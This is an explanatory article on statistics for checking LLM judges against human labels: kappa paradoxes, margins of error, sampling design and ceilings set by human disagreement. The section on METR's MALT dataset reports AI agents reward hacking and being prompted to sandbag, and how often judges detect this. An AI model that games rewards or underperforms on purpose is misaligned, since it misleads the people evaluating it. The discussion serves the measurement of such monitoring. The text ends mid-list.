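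Statisticians can defend either assumption as a model of how raters behave, but neither a PABAK of 0.78 nor an AC1 of 0.87 shows that judge B finds the behaviour. It misses 54 of the 100 transcripts that contain it. A program that answers "no" every time would agree with the human on 90% of the same transcripts, slightly more than judge B does. Its kappa would be 0, but its PABAK would be 0.80 and its AC1 0.89, both higher than judge B's, even though it detects nothing. A rule that admits labels by their PABAK could therefore admit this program's labels.

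*Reliability and measurement error*, a teaching text, gives an example in which two radiologists each call five of 200 x-rays abnormal but never pick the same one. They agree on 95% of the x-rays, so PABAK is 0.90 and AC1 is 0.95, but kappa is slightly below 0. *Observer agreement paradoxes in 2x2 tables* also reports a negative kappa, and an AC1 very close to the observed agreement, for a table in which the raters agree on only one of the two labels.

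### How two papers from 2026 handled the problem

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng et al., 2026) presents an Apple benchmark for agents that use software tools to act on images. GPT-5.4 plays the user, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet judges whether the agent completed the task and whether the simulated user behaved plausibly. People labelled 100 transcripts to check these judgements.

For the simulated user, one annotator found 90 passes and 10 failures. The judge agreed with the annotator on 77 of the 100, with a kappa of 0.142.

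| | Human: failure | Human: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: failure | 4 | 17 | 21 |
| Judge: pass | 6 | 73 | 79 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

Ma and colleagues followed good practice by publishing these counts. The rarity of failures, which they gave as the reason for the low kappa, explains only part of it. The judge caught four of the ten failures and raised 17 false alarms. With the same sensitivity and specificity, its kappa would be only 0.21 even if half the simulated users had failed. Judge C's kappa, by comparison, would rise from 0.26 at 10% prevalence to 0.55 at 50%. Ten failures are too few to measure the judge's sensitivity well, but the counts give little reason to think that a more balanced sample would have raised its kappa much.

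Ma and colleagues also argued that failures of the simulated user don't affect their main results, because removing the scenarios with a failed user preserves the ranking of agents. The ranking is almost unchanged, although two Qwen models with nearly equal scores swap places. But the judge chose which scenarios to remove, and if it misses more than half of the failures, those would remain in the data. The low share of failures in the human labels is better support for the simulated user than the judge's 77% agreement, because a judge that passed every user would have reached 90%.

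The same paper shows that the choice of coefficient matters much less when labels are fairly balanced. Three annotators labelled the same 100 transcripts for whether the agent succeeded, and a majority marked 44 as successes. The judge agreed with the majority label on 86 transcripts, with a kappa of 0.71. PABAK would be 0.72 and AC1 0.73.

Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) chose not to report kappa in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*. They studied judges that compare two answers and tend to prefer the one with citations, even when the content is the same. Two people labelled the pairs of answers to establish which were equivalent. Telling a judge to ignore citations reduced this preference, but strict versions also made some judges declare a tie when one answer was better.

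In one set of 200 pairs, the annotators agreed on 92% and both called 183 pairs equivalent. Zhao and colleagues reported a PABAK of 0.84 and an AC1 of 0.918, and explained that kappa is "known to collapse" when most labels are the same. Kappa would have been roughly 0.1 here. The annotators agreed on only one of the 17 pairs that at least one of them labelled as something other than equivalent.

Whether that matters depends on how the researchers use the labels. Zhao and colleagues mainly needed to know that the pairs in this set were equivalent, and 183 joint "equivalent" labels are reasonable evidence of that. But the labels give almost no evidence that the annotators could identify pairs that weren't equivalent. Reporting a kappa of 0.1 beside the PABAK of 0.84 would have alerted readers to this.

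The paper's explanation doesn't fit the set that matters most to its argument, in which one answer was moderately better. Both annotators preferred the better answer in 91 of 100 pairs, and they agreed on all 100. When raters agree on every item and use both labels, kappa is 1, however lopsided the labels are. The same annotators also labelled 100 pairs that differed only slightly in quality, and both preferred the more specific answer in one. Pooling the two sets gives a nearly balanced sample with 98% agreement, for which kappa would be about 0.96. So the annotators could clearly tell larger differences in quality from smaller ones, and reporting kappa would have strengthened the paper.

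### Does a low kappa reflect the raters or the data?

Critics of kappa argue that it penalises raters for the data they receive. It seems odd for a judge's kappa to drop from 0.55 to 0.16 because the AI system under test became more honest, when the judge still catches 84% of deceptive transcripts and correctly labels 71% of honest ones. Comparing kappas across behaviours is also misleading, since a judge may score worse on sabotage than on refusal simply because sabotage is rarer.

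Critics also object to the chance correction. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* describes Gwet's argument that kappa estimates chance agreement from all the ratings, even though raters make only some of them by chance.

Published examples seem to support the critics. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* compared three evaluators and found that kappa made their agreement on several items look totally unsatisfactory, while AC1 stayed in line with the observed agreement. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* studied personality disorders and reported a kappa of 0 but an AC1 between 0.86 and 0.89 for some diagnoses.

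Defenders of kappa can use the same personality disorder results. Two raters would get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89 if they saw ten patients and one rater diagnosed the disorder in a single patient while the other diagnosed it in none. The raters may be excellent at diagnosing the disorder, but they never agreed that a patient had it, so the sample gives no evidence that they are. The kappa of 0 is a fair warning of this, whereas the AC1 of 0.89 would reassure readers without that evidence.

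Kappa's dependence on prevalence can also be useful. *A Reappraisal of the Kappa Coefficient* examines how labelling errors weaken the odds ratio, a measure of how strongly a yes-or-no label is associated with something else. It concludes that kappa, besides measuring reliability, indicates in some circumstances how far the odds ratio can be trusted. Using kappa this way requires some care, because label quality can vary and two raters' errors may not be independent.

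I think the disagreement is largely about what kappa is supposed to describe. Kappa describes the judge poorly because it changes even when the judge doesn't. But the fall in kappa reflects a real change in the labels for a particular set of transcripts. Judge C's precision drops from 74% to 13% as prevalence drops from 50% to 5%, a difference that anyone reading the flagged transcripts will notice.

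When a behaviour is rare, a low kappa doesn't show that the judge is bad. Judge C has a kappa of 0.16 at 5% prevalence and catches 84% of cases. The judge of simulated users in MM-ToolSandBox had a similar kappa, 0.14 at 10% prevalence, but caught only 40%. Researchers need another measure to tell these two judges apart.

### Reporting agreement on "yes" and "no" separately

In a companion paper, also from 1990, Cicchetti and Feinstein recommended that researchers who report kappa always give two other figures beside it. Positive agreement is the share of all the "yes" labels, from both raters, that the other rater matched. Negative agreement is the same for "no":

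positive agreement = 2 × both yes / (2 × both yes + disagreements)

negative agreement = 2 × both no / (2 × both no + disagreements)

Positive agreement equals the F1 score from the first section. Zhao and colleagues cite this companion paper to explain why they omitted kappa, although it recommends reporting positive and negative agreement alongside kappa. They instead reported PABAK and AC1, each of which is a single coefficient, like kappa.

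| | Observed agreement | Kappa | PABAK | AC1 | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 70% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 70% | 70% |
| Judge B | 89% | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 46% | 94% |
| Judge C | 74% | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 56% | 81% |
| Always "no", 10% prevalence | 90% | 0 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0% | 95% |
| MM-ToolSandBox, simulated user | 77% | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.69 | 26% | 86% |

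The two figures distinguish between judges with the same kappa. Judges A, B and C all have a kappa of 0.40, but the table shows that B is reliable mainly when it says "no". The figures also reveal the flaw in the program that always answers "no", which PABAK and AC1 rate above judge B. In the table for simulated users, "yes" means a failure, and the positive agreement of 26% shows the judge's weakness much more clearly than the 77% agreement or the low kappa, which readers might attribute to the rarity of failures.

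Positive and negative agreement also explain the original paradox. In Feinstein and Cicchetti's balanced sample, positive agreement is 84% and negative agreement is 86%. In the lopsided sample, they are 91% and 40%. Kappa is low in the lopsided sample because the raters agree so poorly on "no", even though they agree more closely on "yes" than in the balanced sample. An example in *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* shows a similar pattern. Two rheumatologists read 46 radiographs and agreed on 83% of them, and the kappa calculated from their readings is 0.45. Agreement was 89% for the common label and 56% for the rare one. A doctor who cares mainly about the rare finding would want to know the 56% figure.

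Positive agreement also depends on prevalence, falling for judge C from 79% at 50% prevalence to 23% at 5%. It isn't corrected for chance either, so readers need a baseline. If judge B had flagged 10% of transcripts at random, its positive agreement would have been 10% instead of 46%. It gained 36 points out of a possible 90, which equals its kappa of 0.40. When two raters use a rare label equally often, kappa is their positive agreement corrected for chance, and the many transcripts they both label "no" do little to raise it.

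Positive agreement also combines misses and false alarms into one number. When the human label is the reference, sensitivity and precision measure them separately. Judge C's positive agreement of 56%, for example, combines a sensitivity of 84% with a precision of 42%. For labels with more than two categories, *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects* recommends checking each category's contribution to kappa, since a common category can hide poor agreement on a rare one.

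## How precisely a small human sample can test a judge

A kappa measures agreement only on the transcripts that people labelled. If they had labelled a different hundred from the same dataset, a judge with a kappa of 0.40 could easily have scored 0.25 or 0.55. A reader therefore needs to know how far 0.40 could be from the kappa for the full dataset before deciding whether it is good enough.

### The margin of error

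The simplest answer uses the large-sample standard error of kappa, where n is the number of transcripts with both a judge label and a human label:

standard error = √[ observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / (n × (1 − chance agreement)²) ]

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from kappa gives a 95% interval. Judge A, for example, agreed with the human on 70% of 100 transcripts, and chance agreement was 50%, so its kappa was 0.40. The standard error is √[0.21 / (100 × 0.25)], or 0.092. The margin is therefore ±0.18, and the interval runs from 0.22 to 0.58.

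The table gives the margins for a kappa of 0.40 when both raters say "yes" to half of the transcripts, as judge A does, and when both say "yes" to 10%, as judge B does.

| Transcripts labelled | "Yes" in 50% | "Yes" in 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | ±0.25 | ±0.48 |
| 100 | ±0.18 | ±0.34 |
| 200 | ±0.13 | ±0.24 |
| 400 | ±0.09 | ±0.17 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many labels. The margins are almost twice as wide for the rarer behaviour because only about ten transcripts in a sample of 100 show it, and kappa depends heavily on how the judge labels those ten.

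McHugh advises against samples of fewer than 30. That is a very low minimum for a judge with a kappa near 0.40, since 30 balanced transcripts give a margin of ±0.33.

Cohen proposed this formula along with kappa. *Large Sample Standard Errors of Kappa and Weighted Kappa* (Fleiss, Cohen and Everitt, 1969) showed that its derivation was wrong and that it tends to overstate the error. The corrected formula gives the same margins for judge A, but for judge B it gives ±0.29 at 100 transcripts instead of ±0.34. The original formula is still acceptable because it is simple and its margins are usually only a little too wide.

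Small samples are a bigger problem, because both formulas assume that estimates of kappa follow a bell curve around the true value. A bootstrap avoids that assumption. The researcher draws n transcripts at random from the human subset, with replacement, keeps both labels for each, and recalculates kappa. After a thousand or more repetitions, the middle 95% of the recalculated kappas form the interval.

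In *Measuring inter-rater reliability for nominal data*, Zapf, Castell and colleagues (2016) tested bootstrap intervals in simulations with 50, 100 and 200 cases. The intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time, and coverage was closest to 95% with 200 cases. These simulations used at least three raters and a related coefficient, but the paper cites an earlier simulation that also favoured the bootstrap for two raters and yes-or-no labels.

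The bootstrap is safer but can still fail when a behaviour is rare. If people label 50 of judge B's transcripts, there is about a one in ten chance that none of them gets a "yes" from both raters. Kappa is then zero or negative in every resample where it can be calculated, so the interval misses the true value of 0.40. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, advises against bootstrap intervals for samples below 100, after finding in simulations that most of them were too narrow. The simulations covered average scores and differences between systems, not kappa, but they are a reason to distrust a narrow bootstrap interval from 50 transcripts.

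### What 0.38 or 0.44 can distinguish

With 100 balanced transcripts, the confidence interval is 0.20 to 0.56 for a kappa of 0.38 and 0.26 to 0.62 for a kappa of 0.44. Either result rules out both a judge whose labels are unrelated to the human's and a judge as good as the median in the medical review, 0.78. But neither result is precise enough to show whether the true kappa is above or below 0.41, the boundary between "fair" and "moderate", and the two together don't show that one judge is better than the other. If researchers tested each judge on its own sample, they would need about 1,800 transcripts per judge before a gap of 0.06 exceeded its margin of error.

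Comparing two judges takes fewer transcripts if both label the same ones, because some of the sampling error then cancels out. *Comparing dependent kappa coefficients obtained on multilevel data* describes a method that recalculates both kappas on each bootstrap sample and accounts for how they vary together when comparing them.

GPT-5's kappa of 0.44 in the airline check came from only 50 tasks, so its interval runs from 0.19 to 0.69. At 10% prevalence, even with 100 transcripts, a kappa of 0.40 has an interval from 0.06 to 0.74, so the judge could be nearly useless or fairly good.

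Even much larger differences can be uncertain. *Looking Complete Is Not Being Grounded* (2026) tested judges on 50 items from humanitarian situation reports written by professionals and 50 from reports written by machines. One judge's kappa was 0.76 on the first group and 0.47 on the second. If these had been balanced yes-or-no labels, the margin on the difference would have been about ±0.30, slightly more than the 0.29 difference. The drop is a good reason to check the judge further on machine-written reports, but 50 items per group are too few to establish how large the drop is.

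The same study shows why researchers should choose their statistic before they see the results. Its plan required agreement of at least 0.7 but didn't specify a measure. All four judges reached 0.7 on percentage agreement, but only one did on kappa.

Very precise estimates need large samples. *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance* gives an example that needs 784 observations for a precision of 0.05, with an expected kappa of 0.70 and balanced labels. By the simple formula, a margin of ±0.05 around a kappa of 0.40 would take about 1,290 observations with balanced labels, or about 4,570 at 10% prevalence.

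### Choosing which transcripts people label

These margins assume that people label a random sample of the transcripts the judge will be used on. Random selection makes the human subset resemble the full dataset, but it yields few examples of a rare behaviour. Suppose judge B labels 10,000 transcripts and flags 1,000. A random sample of 100 would include about ten flagged transcripts, which would give an estimate of the judge's precision only to within about 31 percentage points.

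Researchers can instead stratify, which means dividing the transcripts into groups and sampling from each. If people label 50 flagged and 50 unflagged transcripts, the margin on precision falls to about 14 points. But flagged transcripts are then overrepresented in the sample, so each label needs a weight. Each flagged transcript in the sample represents 20 in the dataset, and each unflagged one represents 180.

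| | Count in sample | Weight | Estimate for dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both yes | 23 | 20 | 460 |
| Judge only | 27 | 20 | 540 |
| Human only | 3 | 180 | 540 |
| Both no | 47 | 180 | 8,460 |

Without the weights, judge B would seem to catch 23 of 26 cases, a sensitivity of 88%. The weighted estimate is 46%, which is correct, but it depends on just three missed cases that annotators found among the unflagged transcripts. It would have been 56% if they had found two and 39% if they had found four. Oversampling flagged transcripts is therefore a good way to measure precision, but measuring sensitivity requires a large sample of unflagged ones.

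Stratifying can also change kappa. *Asking Back* (2026), a study of watermarks for language models, had three people check 200 outputs stratified by the judge's verdict. On one of its two rubrics, the human majority confirmed 86% of the judge's "yes" labels and 92% of its "no" labels. Kappa was 0.78, with a bootstrap interval from 0.64 to 0.90. These figures fit a sample with equal numbers of each verdict. If the judge said "yes" to only 10% of the full dataset, the same percentages would give a kappa of 0.62.

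### Clusters, blinding and held-out transcripts

Transcripts from the same task or the same AI system tend to resemble each other. If a judge misreads one odd feature of a task, it will probably misread it in every attempt, so ten attempts at each of ten tasks contain less information than one attempt at each of 100 tasks. A standard approximation for the effective sample size is the number of transcripts divided by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of transcripts per task and r is the correlation between the judge's errors within a task. With ten transcripts per task and a correlation of 0.2, 100 transcripts give about as much information as 36 independent ones, and the margin for judge A grows from ±0.18 to ±0.30.

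A clustered bootstrap allows for this by resampling whole tasks, with all their transcripts, instead of single transcripts. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) applied one to 135 submissions to find the margin for one of its judges. The method works poorly with only ten tasks, so it is usually better to label a few transcripts from each of many tasks than many transcripts from a few tasks.

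The annotators should also work without seeing the judge's labels, which could sway them and inflate agreement. For *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), a study of how teams of language-model agents coordinate, four experts labelled 100 transcripts without knowing the judge's label, the agents' model or the score. Hiding the model and the score matters because an annotator who knows that an attempt failed may look harder for something that went wrong. But agents' transcripts often reveal the outcome, so it can't always be hidden.

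Finally, as Kirgis and colleagues recommended, the check must use transcripts that were not used to write the codebook or the judge prompt. Arawjo is stricter and considers it cheating even to read a few disagreements and adjust the prompt. A confidence interval measures only sampling error, so it doesn't show how much such tuning has raised kappa.

### What METR's MALT dataset can and can't estimate

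METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, released MALT (Manually-reviewed Agentic Labeled Transcripts) in October 2025. The dataset has 10,919 transcripts of agents working on software and research tasks. METR built it to test judges that look for reward hacking (exploiting a task in an unintended way) and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming).

METR first searched its existing transcripts for suspiciously high or low scores and for words such as "cheating" and "exploit", with some help from automated classification. The search found 103 examples of reward hacking, and a person reviewed each one. It also found fewer examples of other behaviours, such as giving up early. It found no natural sandbagging, so METR instructed Claude 3.7 Sonnet to sandbag and had another model remove mentions of the instruction from Claude's reasoning. Prompting of this kind produced 1,505 transcripts.

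People reviewed 2,690 of the transcripts and found 1,014 of them benign. METR presumes that the 8,229 unreviewed transcripts are benign, but estimates that 6% of those labels are wrong. That would be about 490 transcripts, nearly five times the number of natural reward hacks in the dataset. METR therefore sensibly reported its judges' results only on the reviewed transcripts.

Researchers can use the reviewed transcripts to estimate sensitivity and specificity for the kinds of behaviour that METR collected. At a threshold that flagged 5% of benign transcripts, the best judges caught 87% of reward hacks and 78% of sandbagging. With about 100 reward hacks, the 87% figure has a margin of error of roughly 6 or 7 points from sampling alone.

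The way METR found the transcripts is probably a larger source of error. Reward hacks that produce odd scores or contain the word "exploit" may be easier for a judge to spot than those the search missed, and METR describes the prompted examples as often obvious. In the main comparison, the judge also had to distinguish transcripts with the behaviour from entirely benign ones, which is easier than telling reward hacking apart from other misbehaviour. So 87% may overstate how many reward hacks the judge would catch in ordinary use.

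MALT's label frequencies can't show how common reward hacking is, and METR warns against using them that way. MALT therefore can't give a judge's precision or kappa in ordinary use, since both depend on how common reward hacking is. On the 103 natural reward hacks and 1,014 reviewed benign transcripts, about 64% of the flags from a judge with these error rates would be right. If one transcript in 100 contained reward hacking, only 15% of the flags would be right. Estimating precision or kappa for METR's routine evaluations would require a sample of their transcripts with known selection probabilities, including transcripts that nothing had marked as suspicious.

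### Why each label needs its own kappa

Papers often pool several labels into one kappa, which gives a larger sample but can hide a label that the judge handles badly. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied how chatbots respond to users with symptoms of psychosis. They collected responses from four models to 16 messages based on clinical case descriptions. Two people independently assessed all 64 responses against seven yes-or-no criteria, with a kappa of 0.80, and then settled their disagreements together. A "jury" of three language models labelled the same responses by majority vote.

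The jury's pooled kappa against the human consensus was 0.74. Kappa was 0.97 on whether a response failed to suggest professional help, which with balanced labels would mean a single disagreement in 64 responses. It was only 0.34 on whether a response encouraged or embellished a delusion. A researcher reporting how often chatbots embellish delusions would be relying on the labels with a kappa of 0.34, so the pooled figure would be irrelevant.

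Pooling can even produce a high kappa when the raters agree no more than chance on any single label. Suppose that one criterion applies to 90% of responses and another to 10%, and that a judge and a human each answer at random at those rates. Kappa is 0 for each criterion. But the two raters match 82% of the time, and each says "yes" half the time across the two criteria, so pooled chance agreement is 50% and the pooled kappa is 0.64. That kappa reflects only their agreement about which criterion usually applies. Reese and colleagues avoided misleading readers by publishing the kappa for each criterion.

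Separate kappas have wider margins. With 64 balanced responses, the interval around 0.34 would run from about 0.11 to 0.57, and would probably be wider because the responses came from only 16 messages. Reese and colleagues ran each judge 25 times and averaged the results, which reduces the randomness in the judge's answers but adds no new responses. They caution that the kappas for individual criteria may change in a larger sample. But sampling error alone can't explain the gap between 0.34 and 0.97.

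Agreement often differs widely between labels. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models, measured with a version of kappa for ordered scores, ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 across 21 dimensions. In *The Collaboration Tax*, the judge's kappa was between 0.67 and 0.73 for three labels but 0.51 for the fourth.

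A comparison between AI systems may also need a separate kappa for each system, since a judge could be better at labelling one model's transcripts than another's. Few human-annotated subsets are large enough for that. *ProactBench* (2026), which tests whether assistants anticipate needs that users haven't mentioned, had only about four human-checked items for each combination of model and situation. It acknowledges that this is too few to estimate a kappa for each model.

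### How many human labels are enough

The answer depends on what the labels are for. Kim objects to the usual practice of using human labels to approve a judge and then discarding them. In the alternative design, the judge labels every transcript, people label a random part, and the final estimate combines both. The question then becomes how many human labels the judge can replace. Kim and Arawjo use equivalent formulas:

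effective sample size = n / [1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N)]

Here n is the number of human labels, N is the number of transcripts the judge labelled, and ρ is the correlation between the judge's labels and the human ones. The effective sample size is the number of human labels that would give the same precision without a judge. In Kim's example, researchers want the precision of 200 human labels, and their judge has a ρ² of 0.70. If the judge labels 2,000 transcripts, people need to label only 65.

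A judge with a kappa near 0.40 saves far less human labelling. For yes-or-no labels, ρ is the phi coefficient, which equals kappa when both raters use "yes" equally often, so ρ² is 0.16 for judges A and B. With 2,000 judged transcripts, people would still have to label 171 to match the precision of 200 human labels. The judge can replace at most 16% of the human labels, however many transcripts it labels.

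Kim and Arawjo draw different conclusions from this. Arawjo recommends a ρ² of at least 0.4, which corresponds to a kappa of about 0.6, and thinks a judge with a kappa below 0.41 isn't worth the trouble. Kim argues that even a modest correlation reduces the human work, so high agreement isn't necessary. They disagree mostly about whether the saving justifies the effort. A saving of 16% is hardly a reason to build a judge, but it is worth taking if the judge already exists. Neither argument applies to using a judge to find transcripts for people to read, where the benefit comes from narrowing the search.

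A cut-off at 0.41 is also hard to apply with a small sample. If 100 balanced transcripts give a kappa of 0.40, the true ρ² could be from about 0.05 to 0.34. Matching 200 human labels would then take at least 190 labels at the low end of that range and at least 133 at the high end. Kim warns that researchers will collect too few labels if their pilot study overestimates the correlation, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels for each condition in a comparison. That may be enough to correct an average, but it is far too few to measure a kappa near 0.40, where the margin would be ±0.33.

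Researchers can also concentrate human labels where the judge is weakest. In another of Kim's examples, a judge labels 500 items of each of two kinds, with a ρ² of 0.8 for one and 0.3 for the other. The smallest human sample that matches the precision of 200 human labels has 33 items of the first kind and 61 of the second. This is only slightly fewer labels than sampling both kinds at the same rate would need. The reduction is at most about 13% in Kim's calculations, and about 2% when the judge's quality differs less between the two kinds.

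Another way to improve the estimate is to choose which transcripts people label. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) first have several other language models label the whole dataset and measure how well the judge agrees with them. They then draw 20 random subsets and give people the one in which this agreement is closest to its value for the full dataset. Across 15 datasets of graded text, the method reduced the average error in the estimated agreement with humans by 18.7% and needed 32.5% fewer human labels than random selection.

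The method works only if the judge's agreement with other models varies across subsets in roughly the same way as its agreement with people. That may not hold for a behaviour such as deception, where several models could overlook the same subtle cases. Unell and colleagues also accept some bias in the estimate in exchange for less noise, so the confidence intervals described above no longer apply. They didn't test the method on Cohen's kappa or on transcripts of agents. The method beat random selection in 84% of comparisons when the task was to estimate agreement, but in only 65% when the task was to decide whether a judge cleared a required level of agreement.

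## What to expect of a judge when human annotators disagree

If two annotators often label the same transcript differently, a judge can't agree closely with both, because even a judge that made no mistakes would contradict at least one of them each time they differed. A reader needs to know how well two people agree when they label the same transcripts independently before deciding whether a kappa of 0.40 reflects a poor judge or unreliable human labels.

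Human annotators sometimes agree closely. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people scored a set of responses, and the correlation between any two of them was at least 0.939. If a judge's scores differed greatly from theirs, unreliable human labels would be an unlikely explanation. People often agree much less on behavioural labels.

### How human disagreement limits a judge's kappa

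Suppose that every transcript either has the behaviour or lacks it, and that the judge and the human make errors independently. In other words, among transcripts with the behaviour, the judge is no more likely to miss the ones that the human missed, and the same goes for false alarms. Then:

phi(judge, human) = phi(judge, truth) × phi(human, truth)

Phi, the correlation introduced in the previous section, equals kappa when both raters say "yes" equally often.

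The formula follows from the definition of a correlation, which is a covariance divided by two standard deviations. Let p be the prevalence, s a rater's standard deviation, and D a rater's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. D measures how much more often the rater says "yes" when the behaviour is present than when it is absent. The covariance between a rater's labels and the truth is D × p(1 − p). If errors are independent, the judge's labels and the human's vary together only because both follow the truth, so their covariance is the product of the two Ds times p(1 − p). The standard deviation of the truth is √(p(1 − p)), which gives:

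phi(judge, truth) = D(judge) × √(p(1 − p)) / s(judge)

phi(human, truth) = D(human) × √(p(1 − p)) / s(human)

phi(judge, human) = D(judge) × D(human) × p(1 − p) / (s(judge) × s(human))

Multiplying the first two lines gives the third.

The same formula applies to two people. If they are equally accurate, their agreement with each other is the square of each one's agreement with the truth. Two people who agree at a kappa of 0.50 would each agree with the truth at √0.50, or 0.71, and a perfect judge would score 0.71 against either of them. A judge that scored 0.40 against one of them would agree with the truth at 0.40 / 0.71, or 0.57. If the two people agreed at 0.80, a judge with the same score of 0.40 would agree with the truth at only 0.45.

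| Kappa between two people | Kappa of a perfect judge with one person | Implied kappa with the truth if the judge scores 0.40 | Share of the judge's labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 87% |
| 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 82% |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 78% |
| 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.52 | 76% |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.45 | 72% |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.40 | 70% |

The last column assumes that half of the transcripts have the behaviour and that misses and false alarms are equally common. Judge A from the earlier sections meets both assumptions. It agreed with the human on 70% of transcripts. This means it is right 70% of the time if the human never errs, but 78% of the time if two such humans would agree with each other at a kappa of 0.50.

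If both people labelled the judged transcripts, researchers don't need to assume that the two are equally accurate. The square of phi(judge, truth) is then phi(judge, first person) × phi(judge, second person) / phi(first person, second person). All three values come from the same small sample, so the result is less certain than any of them. Phi is somewhat higher than kappa when the raters use "yes" at different rates. For judge C, which flagged twice as many transcripts as the human, kappa is 0.40 and phi is 0.45.

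### How shared errors break the formula

Independence is the assumption most likely to fail, because some transcripts mislead nearly everyone. Suppose that 50 of 100 transcripts have the behaviour, and that two people both misread the same 15 transcripts. Each also makes five other errors, on different transcripts. They disagree on ten transcripts, so if each says "yes" half the time, their kappa is 0.80. The formula would give each person a kappa of 0.89 with the truth, but each is right on only 80 transcripts, which is a kappa of 0.60.

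The judge with the higher kappa against human annotators can be the less accurate one. In this example, a perfect judge scores 0.60 against either annotator. A judge that mislabels only the 15 transcripts that both annotators mislabel scores 0.90 against either annotator, but 0.70 against the correct labels.

A judge's score above the supposed ceiling suggests that one of the assumptions behind the ceiling is wrong. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* reports a possible case. One of its labels records whether a model keeps authority for itself, passes it to an outside expert or yields it to the user. Two human experts agreed on this label at 0.56, which would limit a perfect judge to about 0.75, but the judge agreed with the first expert at 0.78. The formula is only a rough guide for labels with three categories, and the two agreement values come from samples of different sizes. The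 first expert may also be more accurate than the second, or the judge and the first expert may tend to read transcripts in similar ways.

### Judges that match people about as well as people match each other

In *Learning How to Cube*, Erata, Kouteili and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to break hard logic problems into easier ones by choosing which variable to split on. The model writes a few sentences of reasoning before each choice. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, sorted 388 of these traces by their main strategy, such as choosing the variable that appears most often. Two experts labelled 50 of the traces. Cohen's kappa between the judge and each expert was 0.45 and 0.48, and between the two experts it was 0.37.

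The judge is mediocre by the usual scales, but no judge could have done very well against both experts, because they often disagreed with each other. Going by the published label counts, the experts chose the same strategy for about 25 of the 50 traces, while the judge matched one expert on about 29 and the other on about 31. Fifty traces are too few to establish that the judge is more accurate than the experts, but there is no sign here that it is less accurate.

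The judge's prompt contained five worked examples from traces on which two human annotators had agreed. If those traces were also among the 50, the prompt included some of the answers. That would probably not change the order of the kappas, since the same five traces would also count as agreements between the experts.

*The Collaboration Tax* reports an even larger gap in the judge's favour. Four experts labelled conversations between pairs of agents that each held half of the information needed to solve a puzzle. One label recorded whether every claim could be traced to information that one of the agents had. The experts agreed with each other on this label at only 0.398 (0.31 to 0.49 for individual pairs), but the judge agreed with their majority label at 0.707. According to the paper, the gap arises because experts set different thresholds for calling a claim ungrounded, and a majority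 vote removes much of this variation.

That explanation is plausible, but if it is right, 0.707 and 0.398 are not comparable. A majority label is less noisy than one expert's label, so anyone, including another expert, would score higher against it. If the four experts are equally accurate, make independent errors and find the behaviour in about half of the transcripts, each has a kappa of 0.63 with the truth. Their majority label, with a coin toss to settle ties, has a kappa of 0.82 with the truth. A judge as accurate as one expert would then have a kappa of 0.63 × 0.82, or 0.52, with the majority label. The table applies the same calculation to all four labels.

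| Label | Experts with each other | Judge with majority | Expected if the judge were as accurate as one expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims traceable to a source | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Asked the partner for a fact | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Combined both agents' information | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Recomputed the answer | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.69 |

On the first label, the judge still looks better than a single expert. On the second and third, it appears to beat the experts when the first two columns are compared, but it falls short of the fair benchmark. On the fourth, it falls well short. With 100 transcripts, sampling error could explain the smaller gaps, but researchers should still compare a judge's kappa against a majority label with a person's kappa against a majority label.

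*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* used Llama 3.3 70B to label whether a model maintained, modified, abandoned or replaced its claim after a user challenged it. The judge agreed with the first expert at 0.52 on 320 responses, and the two experts agreed with each other at 0.54 on only 100 of these. The paper concludes that much of the difficulty comes from the fine distinctions between categories and isn't specific to the judge.

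Merging the categories supports this. When "modified" counts as "maintained" and "replaced" counts as "abandoned", kappa rises to 0.67, both between the judge and the first expert and between the two experts. The paper's finding that models maintained their claims in 65% of responses depends on the harder distinction between "maintained" and "modified". The broader finding, that models kept the claim in its original or a softened form in 83% of responses, has better support.

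But comparing the two kappas, 0.52 and 0.54, makes the judge look better than it is, because it did worse on the 100 responses that both experts labelled than on the full 320. The experts gave the same four-way label to 69 of the 100. These should have been the easier ones, yet the judge matched the experts' label on only 31 of them (44.9%). Even if it had matched the first expert on every response where the experts differed, it would have reached only 62% agreement on the 100 responses, against 71% on the full 320. After the merger, it matched 85% of the labels the experts agreed on, which suggests that it differs from both experts mainly in how it separates "maintained" from "modified".

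The paper's second judge, GPT-5.4-mini, had a kappa of 0.40 on the four-way label. Human disagreement alone would not explain a value that low, since a judge as accurate as the experts should score around 0.54.

### The alternative annotator test

Comparing two kappas by eye leaves open how close is close enough. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a statistical test for deciding whether a judge can stand in for a human annotator. It needs at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items, though a strict margin may take up to 150. It works as follows:

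1. Set one annotator aside. For each item, calculate the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the annotator set aside.
2. Record who did better on each item. A tie counts in favour of both.
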